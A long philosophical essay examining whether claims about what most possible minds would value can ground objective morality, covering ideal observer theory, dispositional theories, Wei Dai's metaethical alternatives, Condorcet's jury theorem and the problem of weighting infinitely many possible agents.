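# Can what most possible minds would do settle what is objectively moral?

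## What it takes to say that most possible minds would do something

Metaethics asks what moral claims are about, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. Some people hope to answer these questions by showing that most possible agents, human or not, would value or do the same things if they had full information and time to reflect. Morality would then be more than a peculiarity of one species. But "most" has no meaning here until someone says how to measure the collection of possible agents, including those that don't exist.

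### Realism, anti-realism and relativism

Moral realism, in its traditional form, is the view that moral facts exist and are objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides the ways of denying this into three. Noncognitivists think that moral judgements do not aim at truth. The philosopher A. J. Ayer, for example, thought that calling stealing wrong was roughly like saying "stealing" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think that moral judgements aim at truth but are never true, much as atheists think about claims that a god exists. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on someone's attitudes. The encyclopedia illustrates this dependence with a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1000. The diamond would be worth less if everyone came to think it was, whereas everyone could be wrong about whether it is made of carbon.

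Anyone who bases morality on what most possible agents would value believes that moral facts exist, and so rejects noncognitivism and error theory. This leaves open whether those facts depend on what agents value or are independent of it.

The answer depends on what "objective" means. The word has several meanings, and Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, defends one that comes in degrees. In the most common sense, *stance-independence*, a claim is objective if it is true whatever any actual or hypothetical person thinks or feels about it. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, defines a stance as an attitude or activity "whether actual or counterfactual", which includes the attitudes of merely possible agents. So basing morality on the opinions of possible people instead of real ones does not by itself make it stance-independent.

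One could reply that what most possible agents would choose seems to be a fact about minds that does not become true because people believe it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* considers the claim that Mary believes something. Similarly, the truth of that claim depends on Mary's mind, yet everyone else could wrongly judge that she has the belief, and most people would grant that even Mary could.

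Relativism differs from anti-realism, although people often confuse the two. A relativist thinks that the truth of a moral claim varies with an individual or a group, so that "stealing is wrong" might be true when John says it and false when Jenny does. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, points out that this need not make morality depend on opinion. A man can be tall for a man and short for a basketball player, whatever anyone thinks about his height. Morality can also depend on opinion without being relative. If "good" meant "approved of by Caesar", moral truth would depend wholly on one man's attitudes but would be the same for every speaker. A morality that rested on the majority of possible agents would have the same structure, with those agents in Caesar's place, as long as everyone counted them in the same way. If each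 speaker could count differently, moral truth could vary between speakers, as relativists think it does.

### Five choices in one sentence

Take the sentence "most possible agents would help a stranger". Let *A* be the set of possible agents, *C* the conditions under which they act, *X* the kind of conduct in question, and *w* a rule that gives each set of agents a share of the total. The sentence then says:

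*w*({*a* in *A* : *a* does *X* under *C*}) > 1/2

In words, the agents that do *X* under *C* have more than half of the total weight. A claim of this form is a *majority claim*. Anyone who makes one has to choose what each of the four letters stands for and what fraction counts as "most".

An agent (or possible mind; the two terms are interchangeable here) is anything that chooses actions in the light of information, whether or not it exists. It is not obvious whether a thermostat, for example, qualifies. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can answer such questions without prior commitments about where the system's boundary lies, what counts as the source of its action, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be described as having the goal of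 doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective and no longer an objective feature of the system. The objection counts against the view but hardly refutes it. The paper proposes that a system is an agent only if the rules by which it transforms its input change with its own past activity, a condition thermostats don't meet. The dispute matters for counting because a set that includes rocks and thermostats has a great many members that will never help anybody.

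The conditions *C* are the *idealisation*. Few people want to count what agents would do when misinformed or confused. Hopster, building on the work of the philosopher Sharon Street, asks what an agent would judge if it were ideally coherent, imaginative and informed about the non-moral facts. His example is Laura, who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. Since she cares about getting such facts right, she was mistaken by her own standards. The test relies only on commitments Laura already has, so it does not guarantee that two agents who start with very different commitments will reach similar judgements. Starting points can differ greatly, as in Street's example, quoted by Hopster, of a possible judgement that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

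Saying that most possible minds would do *X* requires a *categorisation*, a way of dividing conduct into kinds before counting begins. Conduct could be divided into "helps" and "does not help", or into "helps while making itself worse off" and "everything else". The behaviour itself does not determine which division to use. Abel and colleagues give the example of a rule that always returns the same action for the same input. One observer can correctly call it adaptive because its output changes when the input changes, and another can correctly call it fixed because the rule itself never changes.

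In formal semantics, "most" standardly means "more than half", but ordinary speakers seem to require a larger share. Denić and Szymanik, in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally equivalent?*, review evidence that writers very rarely use "most" for shares between 50 and 55%, and that its use peaks at 80 to 85%. "Most Americans are female" sounds wrong, although the share was 50.7% in 2008. In one experiment they cite, participants' average threshold for "most" was 53%. Linguists have tended to treat the higher threshold as a conversational implication rather than part of the word's strict meaning. Such implications usually disappear under negation, but the higher threshold persisted when Denić and Szymanik tested sentences that began "It is not the case that most", with invented nouns and stated percentages. A philosopher is free to stipulate one half, but a reader told that most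 possible minds would cooperate will probably picture a share well above 51%.

That leaves *w*, the *weighting*, which assigns shares, adding up to one, to sets of possible agents. Counting the members of a short finite list gives each an equal share, so people don't notice that they are using a weighting. Possible agents do not form such a list, and Topal (2019) shows in *Natural Density and The Quantifier Most* that the usual definitions of "most A are B" have problems on infinite sets. One definition requires that more As are B than are not. Most whole numbers are surely not multiples of ten, but this definition makes that false, because the multiples and the rest have the same cardinality. The other requires that the Bs make up over half the As, which fails as it stands because division is undefined for infinite cardinal numbers. Topal instead measures how often the Bs turn up along the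 number line. A measure of some kind has to come from outside the set. For possible agents, the candidates include equal shares, larger shares for simpler agents, and shares based on the population that exists.

### From a majority to a morality

Even if someone settles all five choices and the majority claim turns out to be true, nothing yet follows about what is good or right. The argument also needs a *bridge principle* linking what most agents would do to what agents ought to do.

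One way to connect agreement among minds to morality is to say that being good just is being what most idealised agents would value. This has the same form as a utilitarian view that identifies moral obligation with the production of happiness. Another way is to treat agreement as evidence of what is moral. The first of the computer engineer Wei Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* is that most intelligent beings in the multiverse share similar preferences because there are facts about what preferences one should have, and species that manage to build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them. On this view, the facts explain the agreement, and they would presumably still be facts if hardly anyone had found them.

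The two bridges face different objections. A commenter on Dai's essay remarked that the agreement could have come about for other reasons, such as evolution. This weakens the evidential bridge, because agreement that can be explained another way is weak evidence of moral facts. It does not affect the identity, because a definition in terms of agreement applies whatever the agents' reasons for agreeing. But an agent in the minority raises a problem for the identity, since it can grant that most possible minds would help and still ask why that matters to it. A similar gap exists in physics, where theorists often say that our world is "typical" of the possible ones. *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* (2026) points out that measure theory gives the sizes of sets. Saying that almost all possible worlds have a property, relative to a specified measure, does not explain what it means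 for the actual world to be typical. In both ethics and physics, drawing a conclusion about one member of a set from the set's size requires a further premise.

### Weightings and priors

The weighting *w* need not represent degrees of belief, although it obeys the same formal rules as a probability and mathematicians call it a probability measure. A *prior* is a weighting that expresses someone's uncertainty before evidence arrives. For example, a person about to meet an unknown creature might think it 30% likely to be friendly, and will revise that figure once the creature does something. A weighting over merely possible agents need not express uncertainty about anything, because no agent has been picked whose identity we are trying to guess.

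Philosophers of physics distinguish how large a set of possibilities is from how likely those possibilities are. Wilhelm, in *Typicality First*, considers a gas in a box. Nearly all the detailed arrangements its molecules could have lead quickly to equilibrium. A measure over the arrangements makes "nearly all" precise, and Wilhelm uses it to represent the sizes of sets of arrangements rather than how likely any arrangement is. He adds that size and probability support different kinds of explanation and guide belief through different principles. In *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024), the measure likewise serves mainly to formalise the word "most", though it also functions as a probability.

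The distinction carries over to possible minds, but the physicists' lack of worry about which measure to use does not, or not easily. By "most" they mean a share of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tiny number. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), all that matters is whether the set of exceptions is small enough to ignore. A wide family of measures can agree about that while disagreeing about sets of intermediate size, and on this reading a statement such as "the set has measure 1/3" loses its significance. But a majority claim with its threshold at one half depends on whether a set has weight 0.45 or 0.55, and the physicists' notion leaves that information out.

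*Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) requires that a typical set have probability one under every initial probability distribution of interest, so that the result does not depend on a single distribution. This suggests a better target for claims about minds, a *robust majority claim*, which holds under every weighting in a stated class.

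It helps to keep priors and weightings apart because evidence can correct a bad prior but not a bad weighting. No observation can show that a weighting over merely possible agents gives too much weight to the cruel ones, because there is no hidden fact about which weighting is correct. A good argument for using a prior in forecasting therefore does not by itself justify using it to define what most possible minds would do.

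### Eight policies, three answers

A small example shows how much the weighting can affect the result. An agent will meet three strangers, one lost, one hungry and one drowning, and will either help or refuse each of them. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible policies. The example treats each policy as a complete agent and assumes that every agent already has full information, so that idealisation changes nothing. By the condition that Kagan and colleagues propose, none of the eight is an agent if its fixed list of responses is the whole mechanism, so the example needs an *A* broad enough to include them. The question is whether most of these agents treat all three cases alike.

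Two policies do: help always, and refuse always. With equal weights the answer is 2/8, or 25%. Most agents discriminate between the cases.

We next weight each policy by the length of its shortest program, so that every extra bit (binary digit) halves the weight. We assume 2 bits for each of the two constant policies, which need only one instruction, and 5 bits for each of the six mixed ones. Each constant policy then has a weight of 2⁻² = 0.25, or 0.5 for the two together, and each mixed policy has a weight of 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125, or 0.1875 for all six. The total is 0.6875, so the constant policies' share is 0.5 / 0.6875, or about 73%, which means that most agents now treat the cases alike.

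The final example replaces the merely possible agents with an invented population of 100. Thirty always help, ten always refuse, and the other sixty help the lost and the hungry but will not jump into the river. So 40% of the population act the same way in every case.

| | Equal weights | Program length | Population of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always help | 12.5% | 36.4% | 30% |
| Always refuse | 12.5% | 36.4% | 10% |
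| Mixed policies | 75% | 27.3% | 60% |
| **Treat all three alike** | **25%** | **72.7%** | **40%** |
| Help the lost stranger | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Help at least one stranger | 87.5% | 63.6% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct in all three columns, which differ only in how they weight the same eight policies. The fifth row matters for any attempt to derive morality from simplicity. Always helping and always refusing are equally simple here, so weighting by program length produces a large majority for consistency but no majority for helping. The last row is more encouraging, because a majority helps at least one stranger under all three weightings. That majority claim is robust relative to these three weightings, but three is a small class. A fourth weighting that gave 60% to "always refuse" would make the claim false, and anyone defending it would have to explain what is wrong with that weighting.

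Serious arguments from a majority of possible minds use far larger sets and more sophisticated weightings, but they raise the same questions as the eight policies. Does the count change when the choices behind it change, and if so, can anyone make those choices without arbitrariness? *Probability as typicality* raises the same problem in physics, asking what justifies the choice of a measure if typicality is relative to one. If a weighting could be justified, would a moral claim that holds relative to it be objective, like the carbon in the diamond, or not, like the diamond's price?

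## Philosophical proposals that ground morality in the agreement of minds

The first philosophers to tie morality to the reactions of idealised minds did not need to count those minds, because they expected them all to react the same way. If every mind agrees, it makes no difference how the minds are weighted, because their total weight is always 1. Majorities became relevant only when critics argued that ideal minds might disagree.

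### Firth's ideal observer

The best-known theory of this kind comes from a 1952 article by the American philosopher Roderick Firth. Firth held that calling an act wrong means roughly that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. According to the online concept index of EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows all the non-moral facts and is "omnipercipient", meaning it can vividly imagine all of them at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and normal in all other respects. Firth had a good reason to leave out moral facts. If the observer had to know which acts are wrong, we would need to understand wrongness before we could say what an ideal observer is.

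Firth's theory doesn't require an ideal observer to exist. It concerns how one would react, much as calling a glass fragile concerns what would happen if someone dropped it. Firth also wanted the theory to be absolutist, so his definition avoids words like "I" and "we", whose reference depends on the speaker. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that this allows Firth to explain how communities can genuinely disagree. If "wrong" meant "disapproved of around here", one community could condemn an act and another permit it without contradicting each other. Under Firth's definition, both communities are making claims about how the same observers would react, so they can't both be right.

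The word "any" matters because ideal observers might disagree. Richard Brandt, who according to Kawall embraced the ideal observer approach in his early work, replied to Firth in 1955 that two observers could have every characteristic on the list and still react differently. Both could know exactly how much an act hurts an animal but mind it to different degrees, because nothing on the list fixes an observer's emotional make-up. Brandt had come across a possible example while studying the ethics of the Hopi in Arizona. Hopi children played roughly with captured birds, which seldom lived long, and adults saw little wrong with it. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain why his own reaction differed, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but did not find one. One case can't show that a disagreement would persist between omniscient observers, but it makes it risky to assume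 that they would always agree.

Firth could appeal to the last requirement on his list, that the observer be normal. But "normal" is relative to a population. An observer with normal human emotions is typical of humans, and nobody can say what emotions are normal for a possible mind without first weighting the possible minds. So the theory arguably already relied on a majority implicitly.

If a theory counts an act as wrong only when all ideal observers disapprove of it, one dissenter in a million is enough to make the act not wrong. The theorist can accept this, make morality relative to kinds of observer (an option Brandt took seriously), keep adding characteristics to the ideal observer until the disagreement disappears, or require only that most observers disapprove. The last option prevents a single dissenter from settling the matter, but it requires a way to weight observers, which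 unanimity does not.

### What "we" would value

Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, came to a similar kind of theory from the psychology of motivation. Michael Smith begins with three plausible claims: moral judgements express beliefs, making a moral judgement is necessarily connected with having some motivation to act on it, and motivation requires desire. Together they seem to imply that certain beliefs necessarily bring desires with them, yet what someone believes about the world is distinct from what they want to do about it. Smith calls this conflict "the moral problem".

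On a dispositional theory, believing that an act is right means believing that one would want to do it under suitable conditions, so a moral belief is already about desire. Someone who has the belief but no desire at all to do the act is failing by a standard internal to their own thinking. Smith allows that exhaustion, illness or despair can prevent a person from desiring what they believe is right, and he counts such a person as irrational to that extent.

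In his later book *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that people have a reason to do something only if they would all want it done if they were fully rational. A fully rational agent has all the relevant true beliefs and no relevant false ones, and has deliberated its way to the most coherent and unified set of desires it can. Smith expected such agents to converge, partly because moral argument sometimes produces agreement, as it eventually did about slavery. This is weak evidence about possible minds in general, because everyone in those arguments was human. Smith accepted that if fully rational agents would not converge, there would be no such reasons and moral judgements would be systematically false. In his contribution to the 1989 symposium, he had already noted that someone can accept a dispositional analysis of moral judgements and still think that none of them are true.

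David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (2009), the online edition of his contribution to the symposium, identifies values with whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. On the question of who "we" are, Lewis answers that the speaker makes several claims at once and waits to see which hold up. The boldest is that all of humanity would value the thing. A more cautious claim makes an exception for some peculiar people in distant places, and the most cautious covers only the speaker. The second is already a majority claim, although Lewis does not propose a way to measure the exceptions. Egan's *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (2012) describes nonconvergence as a recurring problem for all dispositional theories. The problem gets worse when "we" expands from humans to every possible agent.

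Replacing "all" with "most" also gives up part of what made the theory attractive to Smith, because the link between believing an act is right and wanting to do it then holds only for members of the majority. Suppose "right" means "what most fully informed agents would want", and Ann would be in the minority however informed and reflective she was. She could believe that an act is right, have no desire to do it, and still be perfectly rational.

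Smith himself discusses a comparison that shows how serious this is. The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out that the rules of etiquette apply to people whatever they want. Someone who receives a letter written in the third person should reply in the third person, even if doing so serves none of their interests. But nobody thinks that a person who replies in the first person is irrational. For Ann, a morality based on the majority of possible minds is like etiquette, because she can recognise its norms without embracing them.

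### Most intelligent beings in the multiverse

In 2014, Wei Dai described six metaethical possibilities that he considered plausible, without claiming to know which is true. The first requires only a majority from the start. The table uses his labels.

| | What facts there are | Where reflection leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Realist and internalist | Facts about what everyone should value, which motivate those who discover them | Most intelligent beings share similar preferences |
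| 2. Realist and externalist | The same kind of facts, but the part of the mind that finds them motivating lacks full control | Most share moral values and also have idiosyncratic ones |
| 3. Relativist | Only facts about how to turn emotions, drives and intuitions into preferences | Beings with different starting points can end up with different values |
| 4. Subjectivist | No facts of either kind | Each individual still arrives at stable values |
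| 5. Moral anti-realist | Only facts about rationality | The outcome can depend on accidents, such as a cup of coffee beforehand |
| 6. Normative anti-realist | No normative facts, even about rationality | No decision theory clearly comes out best |

Most minds would agree only under the first two of Dai's alternatives. Dai compares the facts in the first to facts about which decision theory to use or which prior to have. This comparison makes them less mysterious if facts about decision theories and priors exist, but under the sixth alternative there are no such facts.

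Dai counts the intelligent beings that exist somewhere in the multiverse, a smaller collection than all the agents someone could describe. He allows for some paperclip maximisers, imaginary artificial agents whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In his story they are a relatively minor presence, or more sophisticated minds tend to take them over. This approach gives extra weight to successful minds. Losing a war makes a paperclip maximiser less influential but no less possible, and a species that never builds a large civilisation counts for little. The first alternative could therefore be true even if the vast majority of agent designs cared about nothing but paperclips.

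The story assumes that the civilisations that spread also tend to be good at discovering moral facts. Dai offers this as a possibility and gives no evidence for it. Ruthless civilisations might instead expand faster because moral scruples don't slow them down. Dai does exclude cases where beings with different values end up alike because they struck a bargain, since the agreement has to come from the moral facts.

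### Campolo's argument about conscious agents

Dai's first alternative assumes that beings who discover the moral facts will act on them. In August 2025 Michele Campolo, an independent researcher, argued that a large class of agents would. Campolo claims that for any conscious agent there is some knowledge such that the agent acts morally if it has that knowledge. For Campolo, a conscious agent has experiences that feel good or bad, distinguishes what it does from what happens to it, and can change its behaviour because of what it knows. It acts morally if it takes the experiences of others into account in a roughly impartial way, and does so because its own reasoning identifies them as important. A robot that behaves well at random fails the second condition, as does a four-year-old who behaves well only because she can't bear to see her parents upset.

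The argument follows an agent as it learns. Pleasant and unpleasant experiences shape its behaviour from the beginning. True beliefs are usually more useful than false ones, so the agent learns to reason reliably and to act on its conclusions. It also notices that intense suffering seems important, even to someone who isn't suffering. Campolo asks readers to imagine calmly pressing a button, after thinking for as long as they like, to save themselves from great suffering in the near future. In a second case, the button would save a stranger, and neither guilt nor empathy nor any later reward would affect the reader. Those who press it again have reasoned in much the same way both times. Campolo infers that suffering seems to matter to a rational agent regardless of who experiences it.

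An agent might instead conclude that nothing matters. Campolo responds with a wager. If nothing matters, the agent loses nothing of importance by acting morally, but if some things do matter, a great deal could be at stake, so even a small degree of belief in morality should decide what the agent does. Campolo also considers agents whose different built-in biases lead them to irreconcilable values. An agent that understood its biases well enough to change them would have to ask why it should keep them. If it thinks its own biases are better than others, it accepts that values can be compared. If it thinks none are better, it is in the same position as the nihilist, and the wager applies.

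The step from one's own suffering to the stranger's is the hardest to accept. An egoist can consistently say that each agent has a reason to avoid its own suffering but no reason to prevent anyone else's. Many readers would press the second button, but they are all human, so their choice is poor evidence about conscious agents in general. Campolo concedes that the thought experiment doesn't prove anything. The wager also fails if it is equally credible that the agent should increase suffering, because the two views would cancel out. In a second essay, from April 2026, Campolo replies that such a view would have far less support, because feeling good obviously feels better than feeling bad. But that is a fact about how an experience feels to whoever has it, and it doesn't by itself establish what anyone should do about other people's experiences.

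As worded, the claim is also weaker than it sounds. Even if *some* knowledge would make an agent act morally, further knowledge might change its mind again. An idealisation with full information requires the stronger claim that the agent would still act morally once it knew everything.

The 2026 essay imagines a device that lets one conscious being temporarily have another's experiences. Campolo predicts that agents with unlimited use of it would act to reduce suffering and improve wellbeing, at least to some extent, if they meet three conditions. Their model of the world must be complex enough to represent the things that might matter. Their reasoning about what to do must be unrestricted in topic and goal, and able to affect what they do. And they must not be like a hypothetical agent that recognises some things as important but never acts accordingly.

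Each condition excludes a group of potential dissenters. The first excludes agents too simple to think about other minds, the second an agent that can act only on reasoning about how to make paperclips, and the third agents unmoved by moral conclusions. The 2025 argument also excluded some agents. One commenter proposed a stamp collector, a machine with a perfectly accurate model of reality that always produces whatever output leads to the most stamps. Campolo answered that the argument applied to such a machine only if it was also a conscious agent, and that a conscious agent would eventually ask whether stamps were worth collecting. Humans who behave cruelly are not counterexamples either, because none of them has had anything close to the relevant knowledge, such as a week spent living through the worst experiences any human has had.

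If the claim about all conscious agents turns out to be false, Campolo falls back on the claim that some class of agents, including at least some humans, acts morally with enough knowledge. Campolo is open about this restriction and admits to being unable to say exactly which properties define the class. The restriction is legitimate, but we can infer little from the narrower claim about most possible minds until someone assigns the class a weight. Suppose the class has 10% of the total weight, and agents with 95% of that weight act morally. Then only 9.5% of the total is guaranteed to act morally, and the 90% outside the class might or might not. One could declare that only agents in the class count, which amounts to giving the rest a weight of zero, but that would need its own defence.

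The conditions would also become empty if the only way to tell whether an agent reasons without restrictions were to see whether it ends up moral. To avoid this, Campolo treats the claim as a prediction about artificial agents. Evidence that agents built without moral directives come to act morally would support it, and evidence that they never do would count against it. A clean test would be difficult because, as Campolo notes, any agent trained on a large amount of human writing already has some model of morality.

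### When agreement is evidence

Dai's first alternative relies on the *evidential* bridge principle, which treats agreement as a sign of moral truth. This principle works well with majority agreement because evidence comes in degrees and doesn't require every witness to be right.

The most precise argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number of judges, *n*, answer a yes-or-no question. Each has the same probability *p* of being right, and whether one judge is right is independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

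C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 up to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as the number of judges grows. With *p* = 0.55, a majority of three judges is right about 57% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time. So judges who are barely better than a coin can be very reliable together. If *p* is 0.45, however, the majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and adding more judges makes things worse.

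Applying Condorcet's jury theorem to possible minds requires a way of weighting them, because the probability *p* that a randomly chosen mind is right depends on how it is chosen. Suppose there are two kinds of mind. One answers moral questions correctly 70% of the time and the other 40% of the time. If each kind gets half the total weight, *p* = 0.55. If the same minds are weighted so that the second kind gets three quarters of the total, *p* = 0.475, and the majority of 101 judges drawn this way is right only about 31% of the time.

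Condorcet's jury theorem adds nothing to the argument when the judges are all the possible minds and each has a definite opinion. In that case, assuming that a mind drawn at random has a probability above one half of being right is the same as assuming that minds with more than half of the weight are right, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. The theorem could still help someone who has met a sample of minds and has separate grounds for thinking them competent, but it is hard to see how anyone could check competence in ethics without already knowing some of the answers.

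Independence depends on the weighting as well. Suppose the 101 judges belong to five families of roughly equal size, and the members of each family always give the same answer. There are then only five independent opinions, and the probability that the majority is right falls from 84% to about 59%. A common evolutionary origin could have this effect among animals. Merely possible minds can't copy one another, but a weighting concentrated on slight variations of one design will count nearly the same opinion many times.

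### When agreement makes things right

The *constitutive* bridge principle holds that the agreement of idealised minds makes an act right, as in ideal observer theories. Their competence is not an issue, because there is no independent truth for them to get wrong.

The oldest objection comes from Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The same question applies to ideal observers. If they disapprove of cruelty because it is wrong, their disapproval does not explain why it is wrong. If cruelty is wrong only because they disapprove, they seem to have had no reason for disapproving, and might as well have approved.

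The best reply to the charge of arbitrariness is that the observers have reasons that are not moral facts. They disapprove of cruelty because it hurts. This is no more circular than saying that tomatoes look red because of how they reflect light, while being red consists in looking red to normal observers. The reply answers the charge for any one observer, but it doesn't guarantee that every observer will respond to pain with disapproval, since some possible minds would presumably respond with delight.

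A theory based on all possible minds has one advantage over Lewis's. If "we" are the people who exist, and a drug gave everyone a settled love of cruelty, then cruelty might become a value. We could try to prevent this by defining value in terms of the dispositions we actually have now, but Lewis thought this made the worry harder to express without removing it. The set of possible minds would be the same whether or not anyone took the drug. The majority would therefore be the same too, unless the weighting depends on who exists.

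Suppose that agents with 60% of the weight would, after full reflection, want strangers to suffer. On the evidential bridge, this counts against the reliability of possible minds but doesn't change what is moral. The constitutive bridge, however, implies that it is right to make strangers suffer. Someone who accepts the constitutive bridge can insist that the majority could not be like this, but nobody has yet given the argument about possible minds needed to support that claim.

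Campbell (2018) defines moral value as the property of eliciting a suitable response from a spectator who is properly informed, rational, benevolent and otherwise minimal. This definition excludes the malevolent 60%. One can defend the benevolence requirement by saying that morality is partly about concern for others, so a spectator without any concern is not answering a moral question. That seems reasonable, but the theory then relies on benevolence to settle much of what agreement was supposed to settle. It also assumes that benevolence matters, so it can't use the range of possible minds to show why.

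According to Dai, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that there are facts about what every intelligence should value, but that only humans are likely to discover them and be motivated by them. This view does not rely on agreement among minds in general, so if most possible minds had vile values, they would be wrong. Dai finds this use of "moral facts" counterintuitive and classes the position with his third or fourth alternative.

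### The coherent Caligula

A vile majority is a problem for theories that ground morality in what most minds would agree on, while Sharon Street's best-known example is a problem for theories that require every mind to agree. In a 2009 article, she discusses an ideally coherent Caligula, a character borrowed from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Caligula's sole aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible, and he knows all the non-moral facts and reasons flawlessly. If he is possible, not every fully informed and coherent agent would condemn torture.

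Smith would have to say that Caligula is not fully rational. But Caligula can meet the requirement that desires be coherent and unified, because he has a single overriding aim. A stricter notion of rationality that required impartiality would exclude him, but it would put a moral requirement into the definition of reason. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard tries to avoid this. She argues that anyone who treats their own choices as worth making is committed to valuing the capacity to choose, in others as well as in themselves. Caligula could answer that he values his own capacity to choose because it is his, and it isn't clear that he contradicts himself.

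Campolo would answer that Caligula lacks knowledge, because he has never felt what his victims feel. This answer deserves to be taken seriously, because much real cruelty does depend on not imagining its effects. But Street's Caligula wants his victims to suffer, so he would use accurate knowledge of their suffering to judge how well he was achieving his aim.

Street accepts that Caligula has reason to torture people. Everyone else has excellent reasons to stop him, and she thinks that once we imagine how alien he would be, it seems less strange that he has no reason to be moral. Her position is consistent, but it means giving up on showing that he is making a mistake.

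Counting minds seems to preserve that hope without a proof that Caligula is impossible, since a majority theory is compatible with his being coherent as long as he is outnumbered. But coherence doesn't make him rare. For each coherent agent that aims to reduce the suffering of others, we can describe an equally coherent one that aims to increase it.

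## Why counting every possible mind equally gives no single answer

Matching every kind agent with a cruel one suggests that neither group is in the majority, but only if each agent counts as much as its partner. Counting every possible mind equally seems the most natural method, because any other gives some minds more weight than others. It works for a short list like the eight policies, but for larger collections there are either many incompatible ways to count minds equally or none.

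### Two to the trillionth power

In 2008, Yudkowsky argued against generalising about all possible minds. He considered only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, but the number of bit strings within that limit still has about 300 billion digits. A universal claim, such as "all minds value honesty", therefore has an enormous number of chances to be false, since one exception is enough, and an existential claim, such as "some mind values honesty above everything else", has just as many chances to be true, since one example is enough. He concluded that we should resist saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

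Not every string specifies a mind, and some universal claims are true by definition (for example, no mind that always refuses ever helps). Still, the argument is a serious problem for theories like Firth's and Smith's, whose defenders have to show that idealisation removes all the exceptions.

The argument doesn't affect claims about *most* minds, because the size of the collection makes exceptions likely but doesn't determine their share. Suppose each mind within the limit independently had one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of not valuing honesty. There would almost certainly be more exceptions than anyone could count, but they would make up only about one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the total. Most minds would still value honesty, even though the claim that all of them do would be false.

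Yudkowsky also pointed out that people tend to predict what a generic mind would do by imagining themselves in its place, which mostly tells them what a human would do. A claim about what most possible minds would do has little support if it rests on this kind of imagination, though it could still be true.

Limiting descriptions to a trillion bits makes the collection finite, so each string can be counted once. But just over half of all strings within any limit have exactly the maximum length, and 99.9% are within nine bits of it. A claim about most minds specifiable in a trillion bits is therefore about minds with descriptions almost exactly a trillion bits long. Choosing a limit of a billion bits would mean counting almost entirely different minds, and it is hard to see what could make one limit correct.

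### No equal shares in an infinite list

Without a limit, there are infinitely many programs. They are *countable*, meaning that one could list them, for instance by length and then alphabetically, with every program at some finite position. Mathematicians normally require a weighting to be *countably additive*, meaning that if a set consists of a sequence of non-overlapping parts, its weight must be the sum of their weights, even if the sequence never ends.

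No countably additive weighting with a total of 1 gives every agent in an infinite list the same weight. If each agent has a weight *c* greater than 0, any group of more than 1/*c* agents weighs more than 1. For example, if each agent weighs a millionth, a million and one of them already weigh too much. If each agent has a weight of 0, the whole list weighs 0. Shackel notes the same limitation for any countably infinite set of possibilities in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007).

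One could give up countable additivity and require only that weights add up correctly for finitely many parts. Some axiomatisations of probability do this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought that nobody had properly justified the stronger requirement. Each agent could then have a weight of 0 while the whole list has a weight of 1. But this does almost nothing to settle what most agents would do. If infinitely many agents help strangers and infinitely many refuse, the helpers could have 10% of the total weight, or 50%, or 90%, even though each individual has a weight of 0.

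Another approach is to go down the list and see what share of the agents so far are helpers. This is the method Topal uses to measure sets of whole numbers. In the usual order, half of the numbers are even in the long run. But suppose we list two odd numbers, then one even number, and continue in the same way:

1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the long-run share of even numbers has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. With nine odd numbers before each even one, the share would be 1/10.

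Unlike whole numbers, possible minds have no familiar order. We could list them as programs in alphabetical order, but the list would change if we switched to another programming language. If there are infinitely many helpers and infinitely many refusers, helpers make up a third of the total in some lists and two thirds in others. Pairing kind agents with cruel ones doesn't give a single answer either. When there are infinitely many of both, we can match each kind agent with one cruel agent, or with a thousand, and leave nobody out.

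### Chords and cubes

The idea of equal shares comes from probability theory, where it is called the *principle of indifference*. As the economist John Maynard Keynes formulated it, if we know of no reason to expect one of several alternatives rather than another, they are equally probable relative to what we know. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano’s Solution to Bertrand’s Paradox*, points out that this is hard to deny. If we have no more reason to expect the king of hearts than the ace of spades, it seems senseless to call one of them more probable. Dice also have a physical justification, which Norton explains in *Problems for Probability*. We make sure that they are perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Neither justification carries over directly to merely possible minds, because no physical process like a roll selects one of them and we aren't waiting to find out which one will come up.

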